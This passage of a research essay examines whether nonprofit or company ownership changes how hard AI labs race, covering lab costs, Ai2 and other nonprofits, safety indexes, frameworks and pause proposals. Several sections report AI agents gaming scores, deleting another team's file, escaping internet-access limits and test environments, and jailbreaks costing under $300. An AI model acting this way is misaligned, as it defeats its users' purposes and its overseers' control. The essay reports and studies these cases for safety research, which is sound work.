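A lab could avoid most of these costs by letting other labs go first. At the rates in the table, MiniMax's 2025 costs come to about $420 million a year and Z.ai's to about $620 million, or 4% and 6% of Anthropic's. The Gates Foundation's budget could support more than a dozen labs of this size.

Following the leading labs is cheap partly because they have already paid to find out what works. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million out of $5 billion in development spending, so a follower that knew exactly what to copy could in theory avoid the other $4.5 billion. Waiting also saves money because chips improve. If performance per dollar rises 49% each year, repeating those runs a year later would cost about $335 million.

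Real followers know much less than that. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 23% of MiniMax's research compute and 12% of Z.ai's, so both companies spent most of their research compute on other things. R1, a model from another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests with perhaps a tenth of the training compute. That comparison leaves out DeepSeek's experiments, and the figure for o1 is a guess.

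Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether such methods can make up for having a tenth of a leader's compute. New algorithms and borrowed ideas help rich labs about as much as poor ones. Followers' largest advantage probably comes from training on a stronger model's outputs, which may cut the compute they need several-fold. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. A charity might not want to copy a rival against its wishes, and no follower can copy a model that its developer keeps from the public, as Anthropic at first did with Claude Mythos Preview.

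Models with publicly downloadable weights have nevertheless stayed fairly close behind the best closed ones, with a roughly constant lag. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to become widely available in less than a year. The lag could grow as American labs open much larger data centres. Tang Jie, who runs the company behind Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

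An American nonprofit would have higher costs than Z.ai, since early-career researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. But doubling Z.ai's staff costs would raise its total costs by less than a quarter.

More seriously, a follower's costs grow with the leader's. If Z.ai's costs rose 3.5-fold a year from 2025, they would be about $2.2 billion in 2026, $7.6 billion in 2027 and $27 billion in 2028. Unless the leaders slowed down, a donor with $9 billion a year could pay for a lab about a year behind the frontier through 2027, compared with 2025 for a lab at the frontier.

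In the Armstrong model, a follower that stays further back also lets the leader take more precautions. But a nonprofit that chose this position would give up the early access to dangerous models that Anthropic considers essential for safety research. It would also depend on other labs to keep paying for the discoveries it copied.

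## Nonprofit research institutes that stayed below the frontier

A donor with $9 billion a year could pay for a lab about a year behind the frontier, but no nonprofit research institute has a budget close to that. Four that have remained nonprofits are the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, Mila and LawZero in Montreal, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. They are a useful comparison group for OpenAI because they also had no shareholders but never led the field in capability. Ai2 is the closest match. It trains large language models and says its purpose is to benefit humanity, as OpenAI does, and Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set it up a year before OpenAI began, according to Newsday.

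### A large budget from one main donor

Ai2 is rich for a research charity. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, show spending of $97 million in 2022, $111 million in 2023 and $145 million in 2024. It received $204 million in contributions in 2024 alone, about 50% more than all the cash donations OpenAI has reported.

Ai2 has no large endowment, though. Its net assets at the end of 2024 were $81 million, less than seven months of spending. It used to rely on Allen's company and then on his estate, and its main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under Allen's instructions. According to GeekWire, the Fund must give away at least $500 million over four years, on bioscience and the environment as well as AI. That minimum averages $125 million a year for all its causes, less than Ai2 alone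 spent in 2024.

Ai2 has found some money elsewhere. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced that it would provide $75 million and the chip maker Nvidia $77 million for open AI models that scientists can use. Over five years this comes to about $30 million a year, a fifth of Ai2's 2024 spending. Google is giving about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits for a climate model (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Neither company gets a share of future profits, although Nvidia made the chips in the NSF project's new computing cluster.

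### What Olmo cost and how far it trails

Ai2's main language models are called Olmo. The larger version of Olmo 3, from late 2025, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The paper *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that training took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists about 1.4 million chip-hours for Olmo 3.1, roughly two-thirds of the 2.1 million it lists for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI gives away.

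The final run is again only part of the cost. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports 1.49 million chip-hours for the final runs of the whole Olmo 3 family, plus 4.9 million hours on different chips in Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to generate training data. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If that was true of Olmo 3, the whole effort used about $17 million of chip time at the same price, excluding the supercomputer. OpenAI spent about 300 times as much on research compute in 2024.

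Nathan Lambert, who led the later stages of Olmo's training until June 2026, wrote on leaving that the models were "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size (Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*). Test scores also show a clearly wide gap. Olmo 3.1 scored 13.9 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Design for Online's *AllenAI*), while the best model scored 51 after the company revised its tests (*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*). The two scores may come from different versions of the index, so the exact gap is uncertain. Size doesn't explain the gap, because in August 2026 a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with only 27 billion parameters scored 52 on the index then in use, a result that Willison (2026) called "truly astonishing".

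Ai2 has since turned to smaller models. On 30 November 2026 it released five models, ranging from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, which it designed for studying how models learn.

### When the donor's priorities changed

Ali Farhadi, Ai2's chief executive since 2023, announced his departure in March 2026 because he wanted to work on the largest models. Bill Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh whether keeping pace was the best use of charitable money.

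Within two weeks, news came that Microsoft was hiring Farhadi, along with Ai2's chief operating officer and two research leaders, one of whom had co-led Olmo. They joined a team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder. GeekWire found that by May at least ten former Ai2 staff were at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team. They were a small share of Ai2's roughly 200 employees, but they were the people who knew how to build its best-known models. Peter Clark, a founding member of Ai2, became interim chief executive and still had that title in August.

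The cost of frontier work was only part of the reason. People familiar with Ai2's funding told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general yearly grant with funding for separate proposals, and would probably favour practical uses of AI over open general-purpose models. The Fund replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the Fund was still working out its own strategy. Its chief executive then left in May.

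No gift from Allen's estate could have kept Ai2 at the 2026 frontier for long. Allen directed that the proceeds from selling his sports teams go to philanthropy, and the Fund will probably oversee much of the money. The Portland Trail Blazers sold for a reported $4.25 billion, and the Seattle Seahawks may bring more than $9 billion. Together, those sums would buy about four months of compute at Anthropic's recent rate of spending. The Fund could easily have paid for more models like Olmo 3, but if the accounts of its new priorities are right, it chose to spend the money on something else.

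Ai2's researchers seem to have wanted to train larger models than they could. Lambert recalls that they planned to release Olmo 3 by June or July 2025, but then got a "slim chance" to train a bigger model and took it. Ai2 therefore stayed below the frontier partly because it lacked money and partly because its main donor had other aims. Although a nonprofit has no shareholders to push it towards the frontier, it may have a donor who can hold it back against its scientists' wishes.

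Ai2's use of new money supports the same conclusion. When contributions nearly doubled in 2024, it raised spending by 31% and ended the year with a $60 million surplus. It describes the cluster that the government and Nvidia paid for as a shared resource that doesn't rely on "raw scale".

### Mila, LawZero and MIRI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded Mila as a university laboratory, and it became an independent nonprofit tied to Montreal's universities. It has more than 1,000 researchers, but most are students, or professors whose universities pay them. In 2018, Quebec's government promised it about C$80 million over five years, on top of federal, university and company money. Mila spends on recruiting professors, training students and working with industry, and it never set out to build one leading model. It has no rule against advancing capability, and its professors choose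 their own research topics.

More money alone would probably not have turned Mila into a frontier lab, because nobody there can order several hundred professors and students to work on a single training run. Members who wanted to build a business did so outside Mila. In 2016 Bengio co-founded Element AI, which raised about $100 million the next year. The software firm ServiceNow later bought it.

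Bengio started LawZero as a nonprofit in June 2025 to protect its safety work from commercial and government pressure. It began with more than 15 researchers and about $30 million in donations, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. LawZero is developing what it calls Scientist AI, a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own and takes no actions. It could check an AI agent's plans and block the dangerous ones.

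LawZero has chosen not to compete in building agents, but it can't stay far behind in capability forever. Bengio told the Guardian at the launch that the checking system has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. He hoped to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI labs to pay for training at frontier scale. That training would require the kind of computing power that led OpenAI to take investors' money.

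MIRI has stayed below the frontier by choice. Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000, under another name, to build advanced AI as soon as possible. He then concluded that such an AI would probably be catastrophic unless researchers first learned to control it, and the institute turned to the mathematics of that problem. In 2018 it decided to keep most new research secret by default, partly because the results might help others build more capable systems. It later judged that its main research had failed, and since 2024 it has mostly campaigned for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. It has a few dozen staff at most and spends roughly $6 million a year.

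MIRI received about $20 million in cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, enough to cover more than three years of its spending. It spread the money over several years and didn't buy a computing cluster or train large models. The sum was far too small to reach the frontier, but it would have paid for some work on capabilities. MIRI is also the only one of the four institutes to have reversed its policy on building AI. It was a nonprofit both when it wanted to build AI quickly and when it wanted everyone to stop, so the change came from its leaders' beliefs.

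The table compares the institutes' money with that of the leading labs. The figures cover different things, but correcting for that would not close gaps this large.

| Organisation | Period | Dollars a year | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2024 | About $6 million | All spending |
| Mila | Five years from 2018 | About $12 million | Quebec's grant only |
| LawZero | From June 2025 | About $20 million | First donations, spread over 18 months |
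| Ai2 | 2024 | $145 million | All spending |
| Google DeepMind | 2024 | About $1.4 billion | Expenses of the British company only |
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | Research compute only |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $9.7 billion | All costs |

Ai2's whole budget for 2024 would cover Anthropic's recent compute bill for a little over a day.

### Competing for benchmarks, staff and openness

Nonprofit institutes still compete. Lambert writes that Tülu 3, a 2024 Ai2 project, aimed to beat Meta at the later stages of training while starting from Meta's own Llama 3 model. He also regrets that Ai2 was too slow to respond when other labs released reasoning models. *Olmo 3* presents its largest model as the best of its size among fully open models, meaning those whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Few developers do this, so the category is much easier to win than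 a general ranking.

Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives two of Ai2's Olmo models 89 out of 100, level with Apertus, a model from Swiss public institutions, while several models from OpenAI and xAI score 6. Ai2 released 111 models in 2024, and Ai2 (2025) said every release the next year followed one principle, "openness first". Farhadi gave a reason for the institute's low profile in 2025: "We're not selling anything," he told GeekWire.

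Little of this meets the definition of racing. Ai2 watches its rivals, but there is no sign that it shortened its tests to beat one. It delayed Olmo 3 by several months to improve it, which a company losing customers might not have done. A contest over openness also does less damage than one over capability, because the losers can use the winner's data and code. But Ai2 can't correct a mistaken release, because nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them. This risk is small while stronger open models are available to anyone, but it would be serious for an institute at the frontier.

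Competition for staff is harsher, and the institutes mostly lose to companies. In 2024 Ai2 paid Farhadi $2.1 million and four others more than $800,000 each, but it couldn't offer equity or a computing cluster like Microsoft's. Lambert nearly joined a company too, and describes colleagues who had wanted to be professors but felt they had to chase money instead.

### Influence from behind the frontier

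Mila's open research contributed a lot to frontier AI capabilities, although the institute stayed below the frontier and had no product to sell. Attention, the technique that lets a language model give more weight to the earlier words that matter most for predicting the next one, came largely from a 2014 paper by Bengio and two colleagues in the laboratory that became Mila. Google's researchers built the transformer on attention three years later, and today's leading language models descend from that design.

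Ai2 contributes mostly to other people's research. AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* reports more than 50 million downloads of Ai2's models and datasets since spring 2024. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes how Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can make a model look more capable than it is. Outsiders couldn't do this with a model whose training data is secret. But Lambert thinks published methods for the later stages of training are about as far behind the companies' methods as they have ever been, and are falling further behind, so Ai2's findings may apply less and less to the most capable systems.

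MIRI probably sped up the race it now wants to stop. DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met Peter Thiel, who became an early investor in the company, through MIRI's 2010 conference. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it and by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but MIRI's warnings did help persuade ambitious people that AGI was possible and that it mattered who built it, and some of them started labs to build it.

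### Why surviving nonprofits look calm

These four institutes are weak evidence that nonprofits don't race, because they are only the ones still in the group. Suppose donors set up ten nonprofit labs, and four of them aim for the frontier. Three of the four take investors' money and become companies, and the fourth runs out of funds and closes. A survey ten years later would find six nonprofits, none of them racing, even though four of the original ten had tried to lead. OpenAI left the group by taking investors' money and changing its form in 2019.

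Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients stop taking a drug halfway through a trial, and they usually count every patient in the group to which they were first assigned. By that rule, OpenAI still counts as a nonprofit, and the comparison group contains one lab that raced very hard. The drawback here is that the rule also attributes to nonprofit founding everything OpenAI did after investors arrived.

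Comparing only the years before 2019 avoids this problem. In 2017 OpenAI's research director wanted the best results in the field every year and thousands more chips. Ai2, also a nonprofit with a very rich founder, was working on a search engine for scientific papers and a program that answered school science questions. The two labs had nearly the same legal form, so that can't explain the difference. Their leaders' aims are a better explanation, although Ai2 also had a steadier donor and cheaper plans, so it had less reason to look for investors.

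Individual people leave this group, as well as whole organisations. Ai2 created a start-up, Xnor.ai, which Apple bought in 2020 for an estimated $200 million, and the researchers most eager to work at large scale went to Microsoft in 2026. Each departure made Ai2 look less commercial and less ambitious, but the work continued at a company and the number of people racing didn't fall. Not everyone who left Ai2 left the nonprofit world. According to Interconnects, Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a new nonprofit for open research on frontier AI.

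An institute that could afford to build frontier models and chose not to would be much better evidence of restraint, but none of these four has ever had the money. LawZero may be the first to face that choice, if a government or a lab offers it frontier-scale computing and asks for something in return.

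## Measurements of racing across labs with different owners

The companies that can afford to build frontier models have very different owners. If ownership form affects how hard a lab races, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers should differ on some measure of racing. Nobody can measure racing directly, because that would require knowing what a lab would have done without rivals. Researchers therefore have to use indicators that other factors also affect.

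### What the indicators miss

The time between releases is the easiest indicator to measure. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, lists three Gemini 4 models from Google dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Such short gaps may only mean that Google sells many versions of one model. Release dates can also be ambiguous. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a few "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess it, then launched it publicly on 9 July. That delay is therefore not evidence of caution at OpenAI.

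Growth in training compute shows how much a lab is willing to spend on capability, but compute also grows when demand is strong or chips get cheaper. The measure is also hard to compare between rich and poor labs, because Google could double its compute without much strain, while a start-up that did the same might be risking its survival to catch a rival.

The number of days a lab tests a model before release fits the definition of racing more closely, because a lab in a hurry gives up testing, among other things. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days with its new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. OpenAI was a capped-profit company in both periods, so a change of form cannot explain the difference. Testing time is still an imperfect measure, because automated tests may now cover more in a week than people once covered in a month,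 and a lab can test for a long time and then ignore the results.

Labs usually release a new model with a document that describes its tests and known dangers. Google published the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the next month without one, saying it was not a frontier model. A late document may mean that the lab skipped tests, or only that it had not finished writing the document.

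A lab's spending on safety is harder to measure. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. Labs can also count some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, as either safety or product development, since customers want it too. And a lab that spends a larger share of its budget on safety may still spend less in total. LawZero spends nearly all of its roughly $20 million a year on safety, but just 1% of Anthropic's 2025 costs would be almost five times that amount.

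Lobbying may show that a lab wants to avoid rules that would slow it down. The best-known example is Leading the Future, a political fund that began with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes the fund's aim as discouraging AI regulation. A table of lobbying by company would miss Brockman's contribution because he gave as an individual. It could also overstate racing, since a lab that wants everyone to slow down has to lobby for that too.

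All of these figures would be better evidence of racing if researchers could see them change in reaction to a rival's move.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some labs have written this kind of reaction into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind was less specific in its framework of the same year. It presented the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that Google's adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did something similar. In February 2026, Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on its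 competitors' position.

These three companies have different ownership forms, but each decided that a rival's conduct could justify weaker protection. One argument for this is that withholding a dangerous capability may protect nobody if a careless company already offers it. But if ten labs have equally strong safeguards and each may relax its own when a competitor does, one careless release could lead the other nine to weaken theirs, even though none of them had previously thought weaker safeguards acceptable.

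In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern after finding that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices among the 12 would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal by copying one another.

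The low scores come largely from vague wording. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a pause, or would act "as appropriate", without specifying who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a chief risk officer, which is some evidence that its founders' interest in governance had practical effects. But Stelling and colleagues scored documents, and a company may be more or less careful than its framework suggests. They also scored Anthropic before it dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

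California now fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. This gives them a reason to keep the frameworks vague, although the fine is tiny compared with revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

### How the labs score

The widest comparison is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The institute averaged the experts' grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

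Two other comparisons test the models themselves. Gray Swan, a security start-up, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant five times. Its researchers counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with its score, reached a goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using.

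*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get a model to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The researchers got this help from xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but couldn't get it from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The table combines the institute's grades with Gray Swan's results. The cheating rates for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). OpenAI's figure is for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google's lower figure is for Gemini 4 Neon.

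| Lab | Ownership form | Safety score, July 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 and July 2026 | Grade for safety framework | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | C+, C+ | B− | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | PBC under a nonprofit | 2.28 | C+, C | C+ | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of a listed company | 2.01 | C, C | C | 8.0% and 62.8% |
| Meta | Listed company | 1.32 | D, D+ | C− | |
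| Z.ai | Listed Chinese company | 0.88 | D, D− | D− | Among the highest |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | 0.65 | D, F | D | 50.9% |

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two labs with mission guardians, come out ahead in all three comparisons. This is the best statistical evidence that ownership form might make a difference, and it deserves some weight. FAR.AI's result is especially interesting because Google is richer than either lab. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences developers already use, so Google could have afforded to build similar ones.

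But the gaps between companies with the same form of ownership are larger. In the safety index, Google DeepMind scores 0.27 points below OpenAI and 1.36 points above xAI, although listed companies own both Google DeepMind and xAI. The reviewers gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same grade for assessing risks and for limiting current harms. Whatever differs between Google DeepMind and xAI appears to affect the scores more than having a nonprofit parent does.

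The index also counts ownership form as part of safety through an indicator for company structure and mandate, so Anthropic probably scored higher just for having a trust. It would still have done well without that indicator, since it led four of the five domains outside governance. The institute also gives credit for answering its survey, which has little to do with racing. According to the reviewers, Z.ai's score mostly reflects Chinese regulation, because the company has no published framework of its own.

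The reviewers found one weakness that ownership could affect. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At OpenAI, the Foundation's safety committee can do this, but the reviewers still wanted OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the company's internal safety advisers.

### Two Google models with very different results

Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The difference between Neon and Flash is nearly 55 percentage points, more than seven times the difference between Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that cheated least in the test. The apparent effect of a nonprofit parent on AI honesty therefore depends on which Google model is compared with Astra, and could look large with Flash but modest at most with Neon.

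Something other than ownership must explain most of the range among Google's models. Flash belongs to an earlier generation, and the models may differ in size and training. Small differences near the top of the ranking are less reliable. With five repeats of each variant, a cheating rate of 0.8% may come from only a few runs, so OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is weak evidence of a real difference.

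Researchers also can't treat a model's cheating rate as evidence that its developer is racing unless they know that the developer found the problem and released the model anyway to keep up with a rival. Agents often learn to cheat in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards them for high-scoring results, because a shortcut can earn the same reward as honest work. This could happen at a lab with no competitors, while a lab in a desperate race might work hard to prevent it because customers don't want an agent that deletes their files.

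### Convergence, and two labs without guardians

Whatever their structures, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all put financial interests first when these conflict with the mission, Lévesque concludes.

This describes the companies' general direction better than it describes every decision. All three have become more commercial over time, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI halted a training run, and both expected to lose by it. The convergence does not show that the claim to profit caused the change, because three labs that needed the same chips or feared the same rivals would also have become more alike. Each of the three had shareholders or a parent company during the years when they converged, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

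Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines, which Sutskever and Murati founded without mission guardians after leaving OpenAI, could eventually help test whether ownership affects racing. They share part of OpenAI's history and culture, so they match it more closely than Meta or xAI does. Both founders had seen a nonprofit board lose a fight with its own staff and may have concluded that guardians don't work, or investors may have preferred companies without them. Sutskever tried to limit commercial pressure in another way, by launching Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Under that plan, the company has no customers to rush it, but it depends entirely on investors who are willing to wait.

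xAI is a less flattering example for legal forms. Elon Musk set it up in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and CNBC reported in 2025 that it had quietly given up that status by May 2024. A form that a founder can drop without anyone noticing for a year was probably not restraining the company much.

### Offers to slow down together

Labs with different owners have made similar offers of restraint. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Nobody had defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who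 would decide.

OpenAI gave more detail on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed. They proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could loosen as people became more confident in safety techniques. They wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

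A movable limit would still slow a lab that had to wait for better safeguards before loosening it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms restrain themselves in much the same way when they hold their pace to that of safety research. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses movable limits as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is unfair if the conditions for moving a limit are strict, but Downes would be right if labs could loosen one whenever they felt confident.

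OpenAI wants to define the limits with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gives the correct next fragment of text a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Under the proposal, labs would not pass the first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour reached an agreed milestone.

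Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December with his company's figures and two objections. Each lab measures its loss on its own private code, so 0.80 at one lab may not mean the same as 0.80 at another. A limit on loss would also not cover reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. If labs could not improve the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

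Kaplan's objections are sound, but they also let Anthropic avoid accepting the limit as OpenAI wrote it. Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject had proposed. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to accept such evaluators whether or not its competitors do. This makes the offer somewhat more credible than a bare promise, because Anthropic would accept the inconvenience first and the evaluators could later tell others whether it was keeping to an agreement.

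Google DeepMind's position is the least developed of the three. Hassabis spoke only for himself, and he no longer runs the lab day to day. A pause at Google would need Pichai's agreement, and Alphabet's shareholders would probably have to tolerate it.

These offers are some evidence even if nobody acts on them. People at three labs, one controlled by a nonprofit, one with a trust and one an ordinary subsidiary, have indicated that they would accept a slower pace if their rivals did. Taken at face value, this means all three labs are racing. Rivalry explains the similarity more easily than ownership does.

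Competition law may also discourage labs from agreeing to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* includes a shared pause among the ways labs could cooperate on safety, but also identifies restrictions on output as a possible breach of US competition law. Two companies that agreed to postpone their best models would be limiting supply, and customers could end up with fewer products or higher prices. A lab that wanted to slow down with its rivals would therefore have reason to ask the government for permission first. Labs that didn't want to slow down could use the law as an excuse.

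### Has any lab slowed down alone?

OpenAI has paused twice, each time after a failure of its own. Its August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. On 25 September it stopped training and evaluating its newest models, its second pause in three months according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Chinese news site Qianlong reports that one cause was an agent that, five days earlier, had escaped the limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company decided not to restart the training run.

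OpenAI then delayed a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they had an interest in saying so while asking rivals to accept limits. Gray Swan dates the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, less than eight weeks after the pause began. It had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, so the delay may still have done some good.

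Anthropic also cut back after its own incidents. It reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test records and disclosed three cases in which its models had escaped from test environments. According to Qianlong, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training.

Each company stopped because it had found a fault in its own systems, and planned to continue after fixing it. Neither has offered to hold its models at a given level of capability while others go further. Four days before its September pause, OpenAI called for shared international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The same document listed among its three main goals building an automated AI researcher, which would speed up everything else. Judging by their public statements, no leading lab has promised to slow down alone simply because frontier development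 is moving too fast.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observes that the labs' voluntary rules began to erode before governments had replaced them with anything durable. OpenAI's pauses complicate this account, because a lab with weaker written promises was still willing to stop when something visibly went wrong.

### What so few labs can show

The largest index covers only nine companies, so a regression would be nearly meaningless. It would have to estimate the effect of ownership while holding other causes constant, including country, wealth, age, leaders' beliefs and distance from the frontier. There are almost as many possible explanations as companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI are similar on several of them.

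The ranking can prove little about whether ownership form affects safety. If form had nothing to do with safety and every order of the nine labs were equally likely, the two labs with mission guardians would take the top two places about 3% of the time (1 in 36). Among the five American companies alone, the same result would happen by chance 10% of the time. Anthropic's founders also came from OpenAI, so a shared concern about safety could have produced both the guardians and the scores.

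Comparing one lab with itself over time avoids some of these problems, because its country and much of its staff stay the same. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in the winter 2025 index to C in the July 2026 index, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs. This is consistent with OpenAI becoming less careful because it removed its profit cap when it became a public benefit corporation, but both indexes came after that change, and the institute added two indicators for July, covering major safety incidents and military use. Grades at xAI and DeepSeek fell by more, which OpenAI's restructuring cannot have caused.

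### A study that could do better

Researchers would learn more by studying individual releases than by grading whole companies. They could ask roughly ten developers, including Chinese companies and nonprofit institutes, to record each model's planned release date, how much testing they planned, and when each test ended. Rivals' unexpected launches would then provide something close to an experiment, because a lab does not choose when they happen.

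Suppose labs normally complete 58 of 60 planned days of testing, but only 45 when a rival launches during that period. The 13-day difference is a direct estimate of racing. Ownership form would look important if companies with mission guardians lost 3 days and ordinary ones lost 14, though with ten developers the estimate would still be rough. Form would hardly matter if the losses were 13 and 14 days. The labs would have to record their plans before the rival's launch, or they could claim afterwards that they had always intended to test for 45 days.

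Labs will not willingly publish such dates, but embedded evaluators could collect them in confidence and release only the averages. OpenAI already proposed common measurements and incident reporting in September, and adding a few dates to these would take little extra work.

OpenAI's possible stock market listing would be a good occasion to start measuring. Researchers could collect records for the year before the listing and the year after, and compare any change with records from Google and Meta, which listed long ago. They should also decide in advance how to treat companies that change ownership form or close.

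A laboratory experiment could randomly assign who profits from winning a race, which isn't possible with real AI labs. Researchers could adapt the 2026 race experiment with human players by paying some players a share of the winnings, giving others a fixed fee, and sending a third group's winnings to charity. They could then tell some players that they were falling behind. The experiment would show whether people with no claim to the prize still cut corners when someone else is about to win it, although students playing for small sums may behave differently from directors of an AI company.
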